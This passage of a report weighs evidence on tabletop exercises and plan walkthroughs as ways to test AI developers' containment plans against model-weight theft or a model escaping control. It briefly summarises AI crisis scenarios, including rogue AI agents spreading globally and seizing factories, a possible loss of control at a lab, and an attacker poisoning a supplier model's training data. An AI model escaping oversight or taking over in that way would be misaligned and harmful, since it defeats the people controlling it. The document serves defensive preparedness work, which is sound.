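In a tabletop exercise, people review a plan from the perspective of their own job. Basili, Green and colleagues tested something similar on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Each reader took the role of a tester, a designer or a user and had to produce what that person would need. A reader acting as a tester, for example, wrote a test for every requirement and noted wherever the document gave too little information to write one.

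This time the researchers planted the faults. Two documents described everyday systems. The one for a cash machine had 29 faults, and the one for a parking garage had 27. Two other documents came from NASA's work on flight dynamics and had 15 faults each. A pilot run in 1994 had 12 participants, and a second run in 1995 had 14. The researchers left one person in the second run out of the NASA analysis because that person didn't know the field.

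| Run and documents | Usual method | Assigned perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday | 44% | 53% | 0.07 |
| 1994, NASA | 30% | 31% | 0.43 |
| 1995, everyday | 48% | 62% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79% | 85% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. The percentages are for teams that never met. Basili and colleagues formed each team afterwards by pooling the lists of three people who had worked alone. For individuals, only the everyday documents in 1995 showed a significant gain, from 25% to 32%.

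A serious weakness of the design is that everyone used their usual method on Monday and an assigned perspective on Wednesday, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers knew this but did not use a control group because they had few volunteers and wanted all of them to receive the training.

The smaller gains on NASA's documents are relevant to a developer whose own staff review its plan. These readers knew the subject well, and several told the researchers they were tempted to fall back on old habits. "I reverted to what I normally do," one wrote. An experienced security engineer may do the same in a walkthrough, skimming ahead to the clauses she expects to matter, unless a facilitator keeps her focused on the event in the scenario.

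Regnell and colleagues then tested whether reviewers using different perspectives find different faults, which is the reason for combining perspectives. They gave 30 students the cash-machine and parking documents and assigned ten to each perspective. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how fast they found them or which ones. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences.

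The students with the user's perspective wrote use cases, which describe sequences of events as someone uses the system. This was the closest anyone in these experiments came to a walkthrough, and they did no better than students who drew diagrams of the system's structure, which further weakens the case for walkthroughs. The result might not transfer to containment scenarios, because these follow something going wrong, whereas use cases tend to follow a system in ordinary use, but no one has tested this.

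For the same reason, two people at a desk probably gain little by taking turns playing the research director. A real director knows whether she would answer her phone on a Saturday night, but a student assigned to be a "tester" for an afternoon has no such private knowledge. The Lund result is therefore weak evidence about whether involving real role-holders would help.

Guided reading can also be slow. In a 1998 Maryland experiment with 66 students, readers with assigned perspectives found a larger share of the faults but fewer per hour. In a Trondheim experiment with 48 participants, those given more detailed instructions took longer and reported fewer possible faults than those using the NASA version of the method. A walkthrough that finds more faults only because it takes twice as long is no better than ordinary reading, since a reader could use the extra time to read the plan again.

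### What the group meeting added

After reading alone, the members of each team in Porter and Votta's experiments met to compile one list of faults. One member paraphrased each requirement, and the others raised problems they had found while reading or noticed during the meeting. The researchers counted the faults first noticed in the meeting and the faults that a member had written down but the team left off its final list.

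| Share of all known faults | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First noticed in the meeting | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Noticed before the meeting and then lost | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Net effect | −3.3% | −1.7% |

Neither net effect differs significantly from zero, so two hours of discussion did not measurably increase the number of faults found. This is the most consistent result in the literature. The Strathclyde team confirmed it, as did Lanubile and Visaggio, who could not reproduce the advantage of scenarios.

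Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of reporting real faults, and that other reviewers could no longer reconstruct what they had seen. Their teams met within a day or two of reading, but in industry the gap was more often a week or two, which might cause more faults to be lost.

This result removes one argument for tabletops, that talking a document over reveals its faults. It doesn't show that tabletops are useless, because everyone in these meetings had read the same document and knew little else about the system. An on-call engineer and a data-centre shift lead each know things that the plan's author doesn't. If a tabletop works, it is probably because of who attends and what the facilitator asks them.

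To avoid losing faults this way, participants can simply write down the problems they have noticed before the closing discussion starts, and the data collector can keep every one on the list. If the group decides that something isn't a fault, the list should include that decision and the reason for it.

### Explaining a plan instead of approving it

In most organisations, an executive approves the containment plan after reading it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, give a reason to distrust the feeling of understanding that comes from reading. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Participants then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, which the paper calls the illusion of explanatory depth.

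An executive who reads that the on-call engineer "isolates the cluster" may believe that she understands the response. Before she signs the plan, someone can ask her to explain how a transfer of weights would be stopped, from the first alert to the closed connection. This takes ten minutes, and she may find that she can't say what happens between two of the steps.

However, Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion to be far stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. Much of a containment plan is procedure. The executive may be right that she knows who phones whom, but wrong about whether revoking a credential ends a transfer already running. The check is therefore most useful for clauses that depend on a mechanism. It also measures only her confidence, which can fall before she has found anything wrong with the plan.

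### The premortem and the figure of 30%

Descriptions of the premortem, or imagining that a plan has already failed, often include an impressive figure. Gary Klein writes in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He attributes the finding to *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

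That experiment can't support a claim about correctness. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain past or future events, some certain and some merely possible. They looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind, but did not check whether the reasons were right, and it is hard to see how they could have for an invented event. People who gave more reasons may have found more real dangers, or they may have padded their lists.

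The popular version also implies the wrong cause. The effect depended on whether the event was certain, not on whether it lay in the past or the future. People who took the outcome as settled gave fuller explanations with more concrete events. An organiser can use this when inventing scenarios by telling colleagues that the weights have left the network and asking how it happened. During the session, the early injects should still be ambiguous.

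In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak, which is much closer to a containment plan. Some of the 178 participants did a premortem, while others criticised the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing its pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most.

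This is useful to know if an organisation is overconfident, but an exercise that lowered everyone's confidence in a good plan would get the same score. To learn whether the premortem finds faults, the researchers would have needed a list of the plan's actual faults. An organiser can reasonably use a premortem to collect ideas for scenarios, but not as a substitute for running them.

### Closer to security, but without a comparison

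Threat modelling is the security practice most like a walkthrough on paper. Engineers draw a diagram of a system and ask how someone could attack each part. Microsoft's version, STRIDE, has six categories of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students apply STRIDE. Few of the threats the students reported were wrong, but the students overlooked many others.

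The experiment had no group that reviewed the same system without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the method worked better than ordinary reading. The results suggest that systematic prompts don't guarantee completeness, at least for novices. An organiser who has worked through every HAZOP guide word may still have missed problems.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill the gap by comparing scenario exercises with document review, in either security or AI.

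### How far the results carry over

Porter and Votta obtained the same main results with professionals, which makes the use of students less of a concern. The absolute rates differed, however, so a developer shouldn't expect its staff to find 57% of the faults in a plan just because students found that share in a description of a steam plant.

Planted faults are a greater concern because whoever planted them has already thought of them, so they may be easier for others to think of too. The faults in Porter and Votta's documents arose naturally, but the researchers could count only those they knew about, and the Linköping team added more to the list for the same two documents. Any percentage of "all faults" is therefore a percentage of the faults found by then, and the most important faults in a containment plan may not be among them.

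A requirements document also specifies software that doesn't exist yet, while a containment plan describes existing people and tools, so the plan can be complete and consistent but false. However reviewers read the plan, they can't learn from it that an isolation command no longer works, and none of these experiments included faults of that kind.

The experiments give moderate support to the claim that people with a specific task to carry out on a document often find more than people who just read it. This does not happen reliably, and the gain depends on who teaches the method and how well readers know the material. The experiments give no direct support to the stronger claim that following an event causes the gain. The only comparison that came close to testing this, between students who wrote use cases and students who read from other perspectives, found no significant difference.

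### An experiment on a containment plan

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would write a realistic plan of about 40 clauses and plant 36 faults in it: 12 visible in a single sentence, 12 missing responses and 12 that appear only when two or more clauses apply together. Different people, who don't know which faults the plan contains, would write the scenarios so that the scenarios don't lead reviewers straight to the faults.

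Pairs of security staff would then spend three hours on the plan in one of three ways:

- reading it as they normally would;
- reading it with a one-page list of events beside them;
- stepping through the same events and citing a clause at every step.

The group with the list matters most because it separates the value of the events from the value of stepping through them. The researchers would randomly assign each pair to only one method, which would avoid the practice problem in the NASA study. They would also report how long the scenarios took to write, and would give some additional readers that much extra time.

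Each person would hand in a written list before talking to their partner, so that the researchers could measure what discussion adds and loses. Two judges who don't know which method a pair used would mark the lists, as in the work of Basili and colleagues. An assistant would first have to rewrite the entries in neutral words, since an entry such as "at 23:15 nobody can suspend the job" would reveal the method. The judges would count false alarms and assess any fault that nobody had planted. They would also grade each fault by the harm it could do. Usage-based reading applies the same principle to software. Reviewers inspect a program according to its expected use, because the faults that affect users most are the most important to find.

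The number of participants needed depends on how much results vary between pairs. In Porter and Votta's data, the results of student teams using the same method on the same document had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. With only 12 faults of each type, chance would add to this, so 15 points is a safer assumption. The researchers would then need 17 pairs for each method, or 102 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two methods, which is about two of the 12 missing responses. Basili and colleagues put the cost of an experienced developer at $500 a day or more in the 1990s. At that rate the participants' time would cost $51,000. It would cost considerably more today, but an AI company could still easily afford it.

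Testing a tabletop requires another stage, because its main advantage should be that it draws on what the role-holders know. The researchers could give each participant a card with private facts about their job, some of which contradict the plan. One card might state that the deputy named in clause 4 left in spring. The researchers should compare a three-hour tabletop for eight people with a single reviewer who reads the plan for eight hours and interviews each of the eight for an hour. Both take 24 person-hours, counting the time of the reviewer and the interviewees. If the interviews reveal as many of the contradictions, a developer that only wants to find faults doesn't need to hold a tabletop.

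## Field studies of exercises in health, disaster and cyber planning

Until someone runs such an experiment, the next best evidence comes from exercises that organisations have held for their own purposes. Health service exercises have been studied often enough to support several reviews. *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) covers 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. The most commonly reported benefit to organisations was finding gaps in plans, protocols or procedures. Participants also knew more about emergency procedures afterwards and felt more competent and confident. But very few of the studies followed people into a real emergency, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains last or improve a response.

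People who recommend exercises tend not to distinguish between finding faults in plans, making participants feel better prepared, and improving later responses. An AI developer testing a containment plan mainly wants to fix the plan and respond better to incidents, but researchers have mostly measured how prepared participants feel and what they learned.

### What researchers measure

Evaluators often classify outcomes with Kirkpatrick's model of training, which has four levels: reaction (whether participants liked it), learning, behaviour (whether they later act differently at work) and results (whether the organisation performs better). Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, applied it to 13 studies of tabletop exercises on caring for casualties before they reach hospital. Ten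 studies measured reaction and ten measured learning, but only two measured behaviour and three results. Eight also scored participants' performance during the exercise. One of the 13 was a randomised trial.

*Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) looked at exercises held in real workplaces. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered disaster exercises more broadly. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) looked for advice that public health agencies could use.

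| Review | Studies | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues, 2017 | 86 | Few looked at a real emergency |
| Ledbury and colleagues | 22 | No randomised trials, mostly self-reported findings, only two tabletops |
| Mahdi and colleagues | 29 | Questionnaires were among the commonest measures |
| Chambers and colleagues | 15 | Only six reported enough to meet more than half of the quality criteria |
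| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 | Two measured later behaviour |

Chambers and colleagues' review includes 13 studies that describe particular exercises. Twelve of them used questionnaires or other feedback from participants, and several of those also used observers' notes or after-action reports.

Published exercises are also an unrepresentative sample. Nineteen of the 22 in Ledbury and colleagues' review were live exercises, although a survey they cite from four developed countries found that tabletops were far more common. They suspect that journals and authors consider only large, laborious exercises worth publishing. Short tabletops that reveal a minor problem, such as an outdated phone number, or no problem at all are rarely published.

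### Faults that exercises have found

In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) give the most detailed account of faults. Between 2003 and 2006, they and their colleagues ran 31 tabletops with health departments in 13 US states, using scenarios such as smallpox, anthrax and pandemic flu. Nearly all the departments had the same problems, whatever the disease.

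Many of the faults came from unclear responsibility. Participants often didn't know whether the local health department, the state or the hospital should collect laboratory samples, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that transporting the samples was their job. Nearly all departments struggled to decide when to set up a formal command structure and who should lead it. Many delayed it and worked informally while the simulated outbreak grew. An AI developer's staff could do the same if several people are already discussing a strange log entry in a chat channel and nobody wants to declare an incident.

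Most departments also had a plan for treating extra patients at temporary sites, but modest scrutiny showed that most of these plans lacked the detail to be put into practice quickly. One participant said of the tents and beds, "We just don't have pop-up people to staff them." Even counting the available staff was hard, because some nurses and security officers worked at several institutions and would appear on more than one list.

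A tabletop should be good at finding faults like the double-counted nurses. Each hospital's plan can be correct on its own, and the error appears only when somebody in the room knows that two hospitals are relying on the same nurse. Similarly, a containment plan might rely on the same engineer in three separate clauses, to close a connection, save evidence and brief the lawyers.

But Dausey and colleagues had no comparison group that only read the plans, so we can't know how many of these faults would have been missed without the exercises. A careful reader should notice that a plan for temporary sites doesn't mention staff, but the double-counting would be much harder to spot on paper. The researchers also couldn't say how many departments had each problem, because the exercises changed too much over the three years to compare.

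A tabletop exercise also misses some faults. Ledbury and colleagues conclude from live exercises that staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard may not know where it is in a real emergency. Similarly, an engineer who says "I'd run the isolation command" during a tabletop hasn't shown that they can run it.

Field studies provide good evidence that exercises find faults in plans, since the exercises regularly produce lists of real problems. But the studies provide almost no evidence that exercises find more faults than reading the plans does, because hardly any have compared the two.

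### Feeling better prepared

There is plenty of evidence that participants like exercises. After a pandemic tabletop described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They answered at the end of the exercise, so their answers could reflect what they had learned but not later repairs to the plans. Participants in Lebanon also valued the exercise and asked for more tangible pandemic plans, among other things.

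Studies of learning offer somewhat stronger evidence, but they usually only compare the same people before and after an exercise. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* reports that South Korean nurses gained knowledge and competence. The study had no control group because Covid-19 restrictions kept the researchers out of other hospitals.

Whether people judge their own performance accurately is unsettled. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, cite European guidance warning that participants tend to view their own behaviour favourably, which could inflate their confidence. They also cite studies in which participants and outside observers largely agreed, and one in which participants were harder on themselves than the observers. The scales in their own questionnaire were internally consistent,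 but when the same people answered it twice, their answers to two parts did not always match well.

As with the premortem, a change in confidence doesn't show whether an exercise found real faults, even if people report the change accurately. If a developer rates its exercises by how reassured people feel, it will reward organisers whose scenarios are too easy.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

Real events rarely follow soon after the exercises that rehearse them, but one did in Manchester in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, held a tabletop called Exercise Elsa on a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. A week later Exercise Socrates tested the same plan in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at the airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena. He killed 22 people, and 116 more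 needed hospital treatment.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The table gives some of their average ratings (higher is better).

| What responders rated | Took part in an exercise | Did not | p-value |
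|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.49 |

Only one of 18 such measures, the rating of personal training, differed significantly. That difference is probably not due to chance, but people who have recently had extra training could be expected to rate their training higher.

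The exercises may have had benefits that the other 17 results missed. Both groups worked in the same health system on the same night, and interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended. If an exercise improves a whole hospital, comparing two groups of its staff will miss most of the benefit. Comparing hospitals would have been more informative.

The interviews contain better evidence because some of the 21 interviewees described specific changes. One had learned from an exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and did so on the night of the attack. Others said that staff had fixed problems with blood supplies between the exercise and the attack. The new distribution plan was still a draft, and one interviewee said managers would not have used it without the confidence Socrates had given them. In these accounts, exercises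 exposed faults that staff fixed before a real event, which is what an AI developer hopes its own exercises will achieve.

However, these are recollections, and the researchers did not check them against patients' outcomes. Skryabina and her colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises enhanced the response, which is too strong a claim for a study based on self-reports. Ledbury and colleagues are more accurate when they write that a difference in performance between staff who did and did not attend "remains elusive".

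The survey also offers weak evidence that Socrates helped more than the tabletop did. Of the 20 respondents who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop. Five people are too few to settle the question, and commanders and ward staff may have needed different things. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a tabletop is as good as a real-time exercise at preparing people to act.

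Socrates also resembled the attack unusually closely, and one responder remarked that even the numbers of casualties were roughly similar. An AI developer can't count on a real incident resembling the scenario it practiced.

### Findings that nobody acted on

An exercise improves a plan only if somebody then changes the plan. Dausey and colleagues saw departments identify gaps that earlier exercises or real events had already revealed. The gaps had gone unfixed for reasons that included lack of time and not knowing how to make the change. In Ledbury and colleagues' review, 13 of the 22 articles (59%) reported actions that the organisation had taken or would take. The share of completed repairs may be lower, since some of the 13 had only planned theirs, or higher, since the other articles may have left out repairs that were made. The conference paper *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your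 time and money* quotes a similar complaint that organisations keep identifying the same lessons without learning them, even when the lessons concern basic principles.

In July 2004 FEMA gathered emergency officials in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for five days to plan for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They worked on rescue, shelter and medical care for the many people who would not get out in time. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and tens of thousands of people were still there. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam. Follow-up workshops had been delayed for lack of money, and the resulting plan was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

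The Senate's inquiry, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), describes how Louisiana revised its emergency plan in April 2005 to make the state transport department responsible for arranging evacuation transport. The department had done nothing to prepare for this by the time of the storm. Like the oil-spill plan that Clarke describes, the clause would have passed a walkthrough at a desk unless someone asked a question such as which buses would be used and who would drive them.

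Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic over three days in October 2016, with more than 900 participants. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic and listed 22 lessons, including one on how much extra demand the social care system could absorb. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons, according to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). This was partly because ministers had moved staff and attention to preparing for a no-deal Brexit.

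Completing the list would not have been enough, because the Cygnus scenario began with the disease already widespread. Participants practised coping with a pandemic and had little occasion to discuss how to stop one from spreading. The inquiry criticised British planning for the same gap.

In both countries the right organisations knew about the problems and had them in writing, but they lacked money, staff or any immediate penalty for delay. Neither case proves that closing the gaps would have saved a particular number of lives. Both cases are also famous because a disaster followed. When officials repair a plan after an exercise and a later emergency goes smoothly, there is probably no inquiry to record it. Famous cases therefore can't show how often organisations ignore what they find.

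### Evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity exercises are closer in subject to AI containment, but the evidence on them is no stronger. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 exercises held between October 2024 and March 2026 with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. The trainees used a web platform that delivered the injects automatically and included a simulated email client. They worked through incidents such as a phishing attack or a lost phone.

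The platform also logs each team's emails, tool use and time taken to reach set milestones. These records would be more useful than a satisfaction score to a developer that wants to know how long a team took to order a suspension. However, the paper's 24 lessons come from trainees' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, with no comparison group. The trainees also mostly practised on fictional organisations, so the results can't show whether such exercises find faults in a plan that a real organisation depends on.

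Two of the lessons are still useful for testing containment plans. Vykopal and colleagues found that exercise designers naturally think in stories and struggle with what happens if the expected action never occurs. People who write containment plans also tend to forget that case. Vykopal and colleagues also warn that designers who don't find out what trainees need tend to build exercises around topics that interest the designers. An AI company could then write a fourth scenario about stolen weights without ever having exercised the restart after a false alarm.

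There is less evidence on the complaint that repeated exercises train people for the exercise instead of the emergency. Eleven of the 25 exercises were about a lost phone, but they trained successive groups of students, so they don't show how one team performs when it moves from familiar scenarios to new ones. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that health departments improved between 2003 and 2006. No department took part in their exercises twice, so familiarity with the researchers' scenarios can't explain any improvement, but the later departments may already have been more sophisticated.

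A developer could test whether repeated exercises teach its staff to use the plan or only to handle a familiar scenario. Suppose a team takes 40 minutes to order a suspension in its first stolen-weights exercise and 15 minutes in its fourth. The organiser then gives the team an unfamiliar event, such as a supplier reporting orders that nobody placed. If the team takes 20 minutes, it has learned something about using the plan, but if it takes 40 again, it has mostly learned the stolen-weights scenario.

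### Remedies, and how well anyone has tested them

Most of the advice for improving exercises is sensible but untested. Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one main aim, asking participants for specific decisions within a time limit, training the facilitators, and debriefing immediately and again a few weeks later. Much of this advice is based on the written reflections of people who had designed an exercise. None of those studies compared, for example, plans that received a second debrief with plans that didn't.

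The advice to give an exercise a single aim has a clear rationale, even without a trial. Dausey and colleagues first assumed that one exercise could train people, build relationships and evaluate performance, but changed their minds. If participants choose a poor response in a training exercise, the facilitator should stop and help them reconsider, but the same help would spoil the result of an evaluation. A walkthrough meant to test a document is a form of evaluation, which supports having the facilitator ask participants to cite a clause and offer no hints.

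Simpler simulations can reduce the cost of exercises. In *Benefits of low fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found that such simulations can provide many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises and can also identify gaps in plans. Exercise Socrates used ETS. An AI developer might similarly practise suspending a job on a small test cluster before interrupting an expensive training run.

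To get more findings fixed, Dausey and colleagues began ending each exercise by having the department choose up to three priorities and draft a plan for them. They don't report whether departments then fixed more. Given why the lessons of Pam and Cygnus were not fully acted on, it may help to tie the most serious findings to something the company wants. For example, a rule could block new frontier training runs until fixes for the previous exercise's critical findings have passed retests, which would give the company a reason not to delay. No study here tests this suggestion.

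Large organisations could produce better evidence at little extra cost by staggering their exercises. A developer with 12 on-call teams could randomly assign six to hold a tabletop in spring and the other six in autumn. In summer, all 12 would face the same unannounced live drill, and an observer who didn't know which teams had already held their tabletop would record how many minutes each team took to suspend the right workload. With 12 teams, the developer could detect only a large difference, and staff shared between teams would obscure it, as in Manchester. But every team would get its exercise within the year, and the developer would have a comparison group, which almost all of these studies lack.

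## AI crisis exercises from 2024 to 2026

Since June 2024, governments and research organisations have held several exercises on AI emergencies and published accounts of them. How much an AI developer can learn from these exercises depends mainly on who causes the emergency in the scenario and whether participants had a written plan to test.

In most AI crisis exercises from 2024 to 2026, people cause the crisis. CISA held two exercises in 2024 with technology companies on cyberattacks involving AI systems. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held one during the AI Action Summit in February 2025, in which participants dealt with attackers who exploited a supplier's AI products (ANSSI, *AI & Cyber*, 2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises developed by RAND Europe (part of the research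 organisation RAND), the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

In two other scenarios, a model may be acting on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation based on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players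 learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Document tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, first | 13 June 2024 | More than 50 | None reported |
| CISA, second | Autumn 2024 | More than 90 | Draft playbook for sharing information |
| ANSSI | 11 February 2025 | More than 200, plus 50 facilitators and observers | None reported |
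| Institute for Security and Technology | 8 April 2025 | Participants at a symposium in Washington | None reported |
| RAND | Four runs from spring 2025 | 50 in total | None |
| RAND Europe and partners | Published 1 July 2026 | 15 to 20 officials in each country | None reported |

### The exercise with a draft on the table

CISA's first exercise lasted four hours and took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the NSA among the participants. According to CyberScoop (2024), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed.

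The clearest result was a better idea of whom to call during an AI incident. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies, and had helped the companies do the same, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This result is modest but useful, because someone reading a plan can spot that "notify the authorities" lacks a name or number, but needs the authorities to supply one.

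The second exercise is the only one in the table whose organiser reports testing a document. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. Axios reports that the scenario was an attack on the financial sector. CISA had used the first exercise to gather material for the draft, so the two exercises come close to the cycle of running a scenario, revising the text and running the scenario again.

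Neither CISA's page about the exercise nor the account by its host, Scale AI, lists any faults that participants found in the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercise revealed anything that a careful reader would have missed. CISA could have found out with little effort by asking a few people who weren't attending to read the draft beforehand and write down its faults.

The playbook's subject also limits what the test could show. Axios describes two checklists, one for reporting details of attacks in progress and one for new vulnerabilities, along with directions for situations such as reporting suspicious behaviour. Testing the playbook can show whether a company knows what to send to CISA, but not whether it can stop its own model. CISA also aimed to examine companies' response procedures and find improvements to their incident response plans, but the published results don't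 cover either.

### How the French organisers wrote their injects

ANSSI published its facilitators' files, which show how a large exercise works. In the *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, each inject has a time in the scenario, a real time at which facilitators deliver it, a text, one or more questions for the group and further prompts for the moderator. After a television bulletin and introductions, twelve injects cover six days of the scenario in a little over two hours. Groups have 5 to 15 minutes for most injects.

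The story begins with a vulnerability in Alfred, an office assistant made by a fictional company called NeuralForge. NovaTrade Capital, a trading firm that uses Alfred, sees a stranger boasting online about stolen data, receives a blackmail email, and finds its confidential documents published. The scenario then moves to an airport that uses another NeuralForge product to analyse its surveillance video. The airport has authorised the model to order evacuations by itself, and the model orders one after a false alarm. Participants learn only from the last inject that the cause was an attacker tampering with the supplier's training data. ANSSI's briefing for facilitators places this tampering in a hidden phase before the exercise begins.

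Withholding the cause until the end is good practice. The opening is weaker because the television bulletin announces a critical vulnerability before the participants have had to notice a problem.

The questions suit ANSSI's aims of spreading good practice and getting AI and cybersecurity specialists to talk to each other. They would need rewriting to test a plan, and the right-hand column below shows one way to rewrite them.

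| Inject | ANSSI's question, in brief | A question that would test a plan |
|---|---|---|
| French, German and US agencies issue an alert about the assistant | How do you choose an AI model or supplier? | Who receives the alert, and by when do they decide whether to switch the assistant off? |
| Staff receive an email threatening to publish stolen data | What would your organisation do first? | Which clause lets someone cut the assistant's connection, and who is that? |
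| The surveillance team reports too many false alarms | How do you respond to anomalies during a crisis? | At what rate of false alarms may the team take the model out of service? |
| The model orders an evacuation | What emergency measures would isolate the system? | Who may cancel an evacuation that the model has ordered? |

Almost any sensible answer satisfies ANSSI's questions, so they are hard to fail. The first question also takes the group out of the simulated incident, because an organisation in the middle of an incident has already chosen its supplier. A plan can fail the questions on the right if nobody can cite a clause from it.

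Some of the times in the file are also out of order. The surveillance team reports its false alarms at 4:30 pm on day 6, but the next inject, the evacuation, is timed at 12:30 am the same day, and the supplier explains the cause at 1:30 pm. This would probably not matter to a group discussing good practice, but it would make the total meaningless in an exercise that adds up deadlines, so an organiser should check the times in a script as carefully as the wording.

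### What the French participants recommended

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* summarizes participants' answers to the guiding questions. The most useful answer for a containment plan is about what to do first after a confirmed compromise. Participants broadly agreed on cutting the system's internet access while leaving the power on, which limits the damage and preserves evidence. The rewritten plan in the worked example follows the same order.

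Participants also pointed out that customers often adapt a supplier's model to their own needs, and a corrected version may interfere with those changes. They suggested stopgaps such as stronger filters around the model or a temporary replacement. A developer's containment plan could have a similar gap if it includes steps for withdrawing a faulty model but doesn't specify what customers should use in the meantime.

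These are experts' recommendations, and ANSSI states that they bind neither the participants nor the organisers. ANSSI organised the event because it believed that AI and cybersecurity specialists did not cooperate enough, and at least one conclusion repeats that belief. The summary of the discussions identifies the separation between the two research communities as a major obstacle. The participants may well be right, but the exercise is poor evidence for this problem because it was designed around it. ANSSI also lists 57 press articles among its key figures, but press coverage does not show whether anyone's plan improved.

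### Deciding that an event is a crisis

In the three European exercises, officials had to decide when AI-enabled attacks go from a routine problem to a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that without clear triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The participants wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds beforehand.

This finding is stronger than most from AI exercises because it is based on what people did, not only on what they thought their governments needed. It matches the delays that Dausey and his colleagues saw when US health departments had to set up a command structure. But it isn't clear how much time the European officials lost, or whether a written threshold would have saved it, since they might have spent just as long debating whether the attacks had crossed the threshold. Organisers could test this by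 giving half the groups a one-page list of triggers and timing how long each group takes to declare a crisis.

A developer can set much more precise triggers than a government can, because it has the logs of its own systems. In the worked example, the trigger for suspending a model is an alert that the on-call engineer can't explain within 15 minutes. The developer also needs a trigger for telling the government. In the European exercises, governments depended on the information the developer chose to share, so they could start responding only after the developer shared it. If a government promises to act within six hours of a report, but the developer's plan doesn't specify who sends the report or by when, nobody can say how long the whole response will take.

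### Responding before anyone knows the cause

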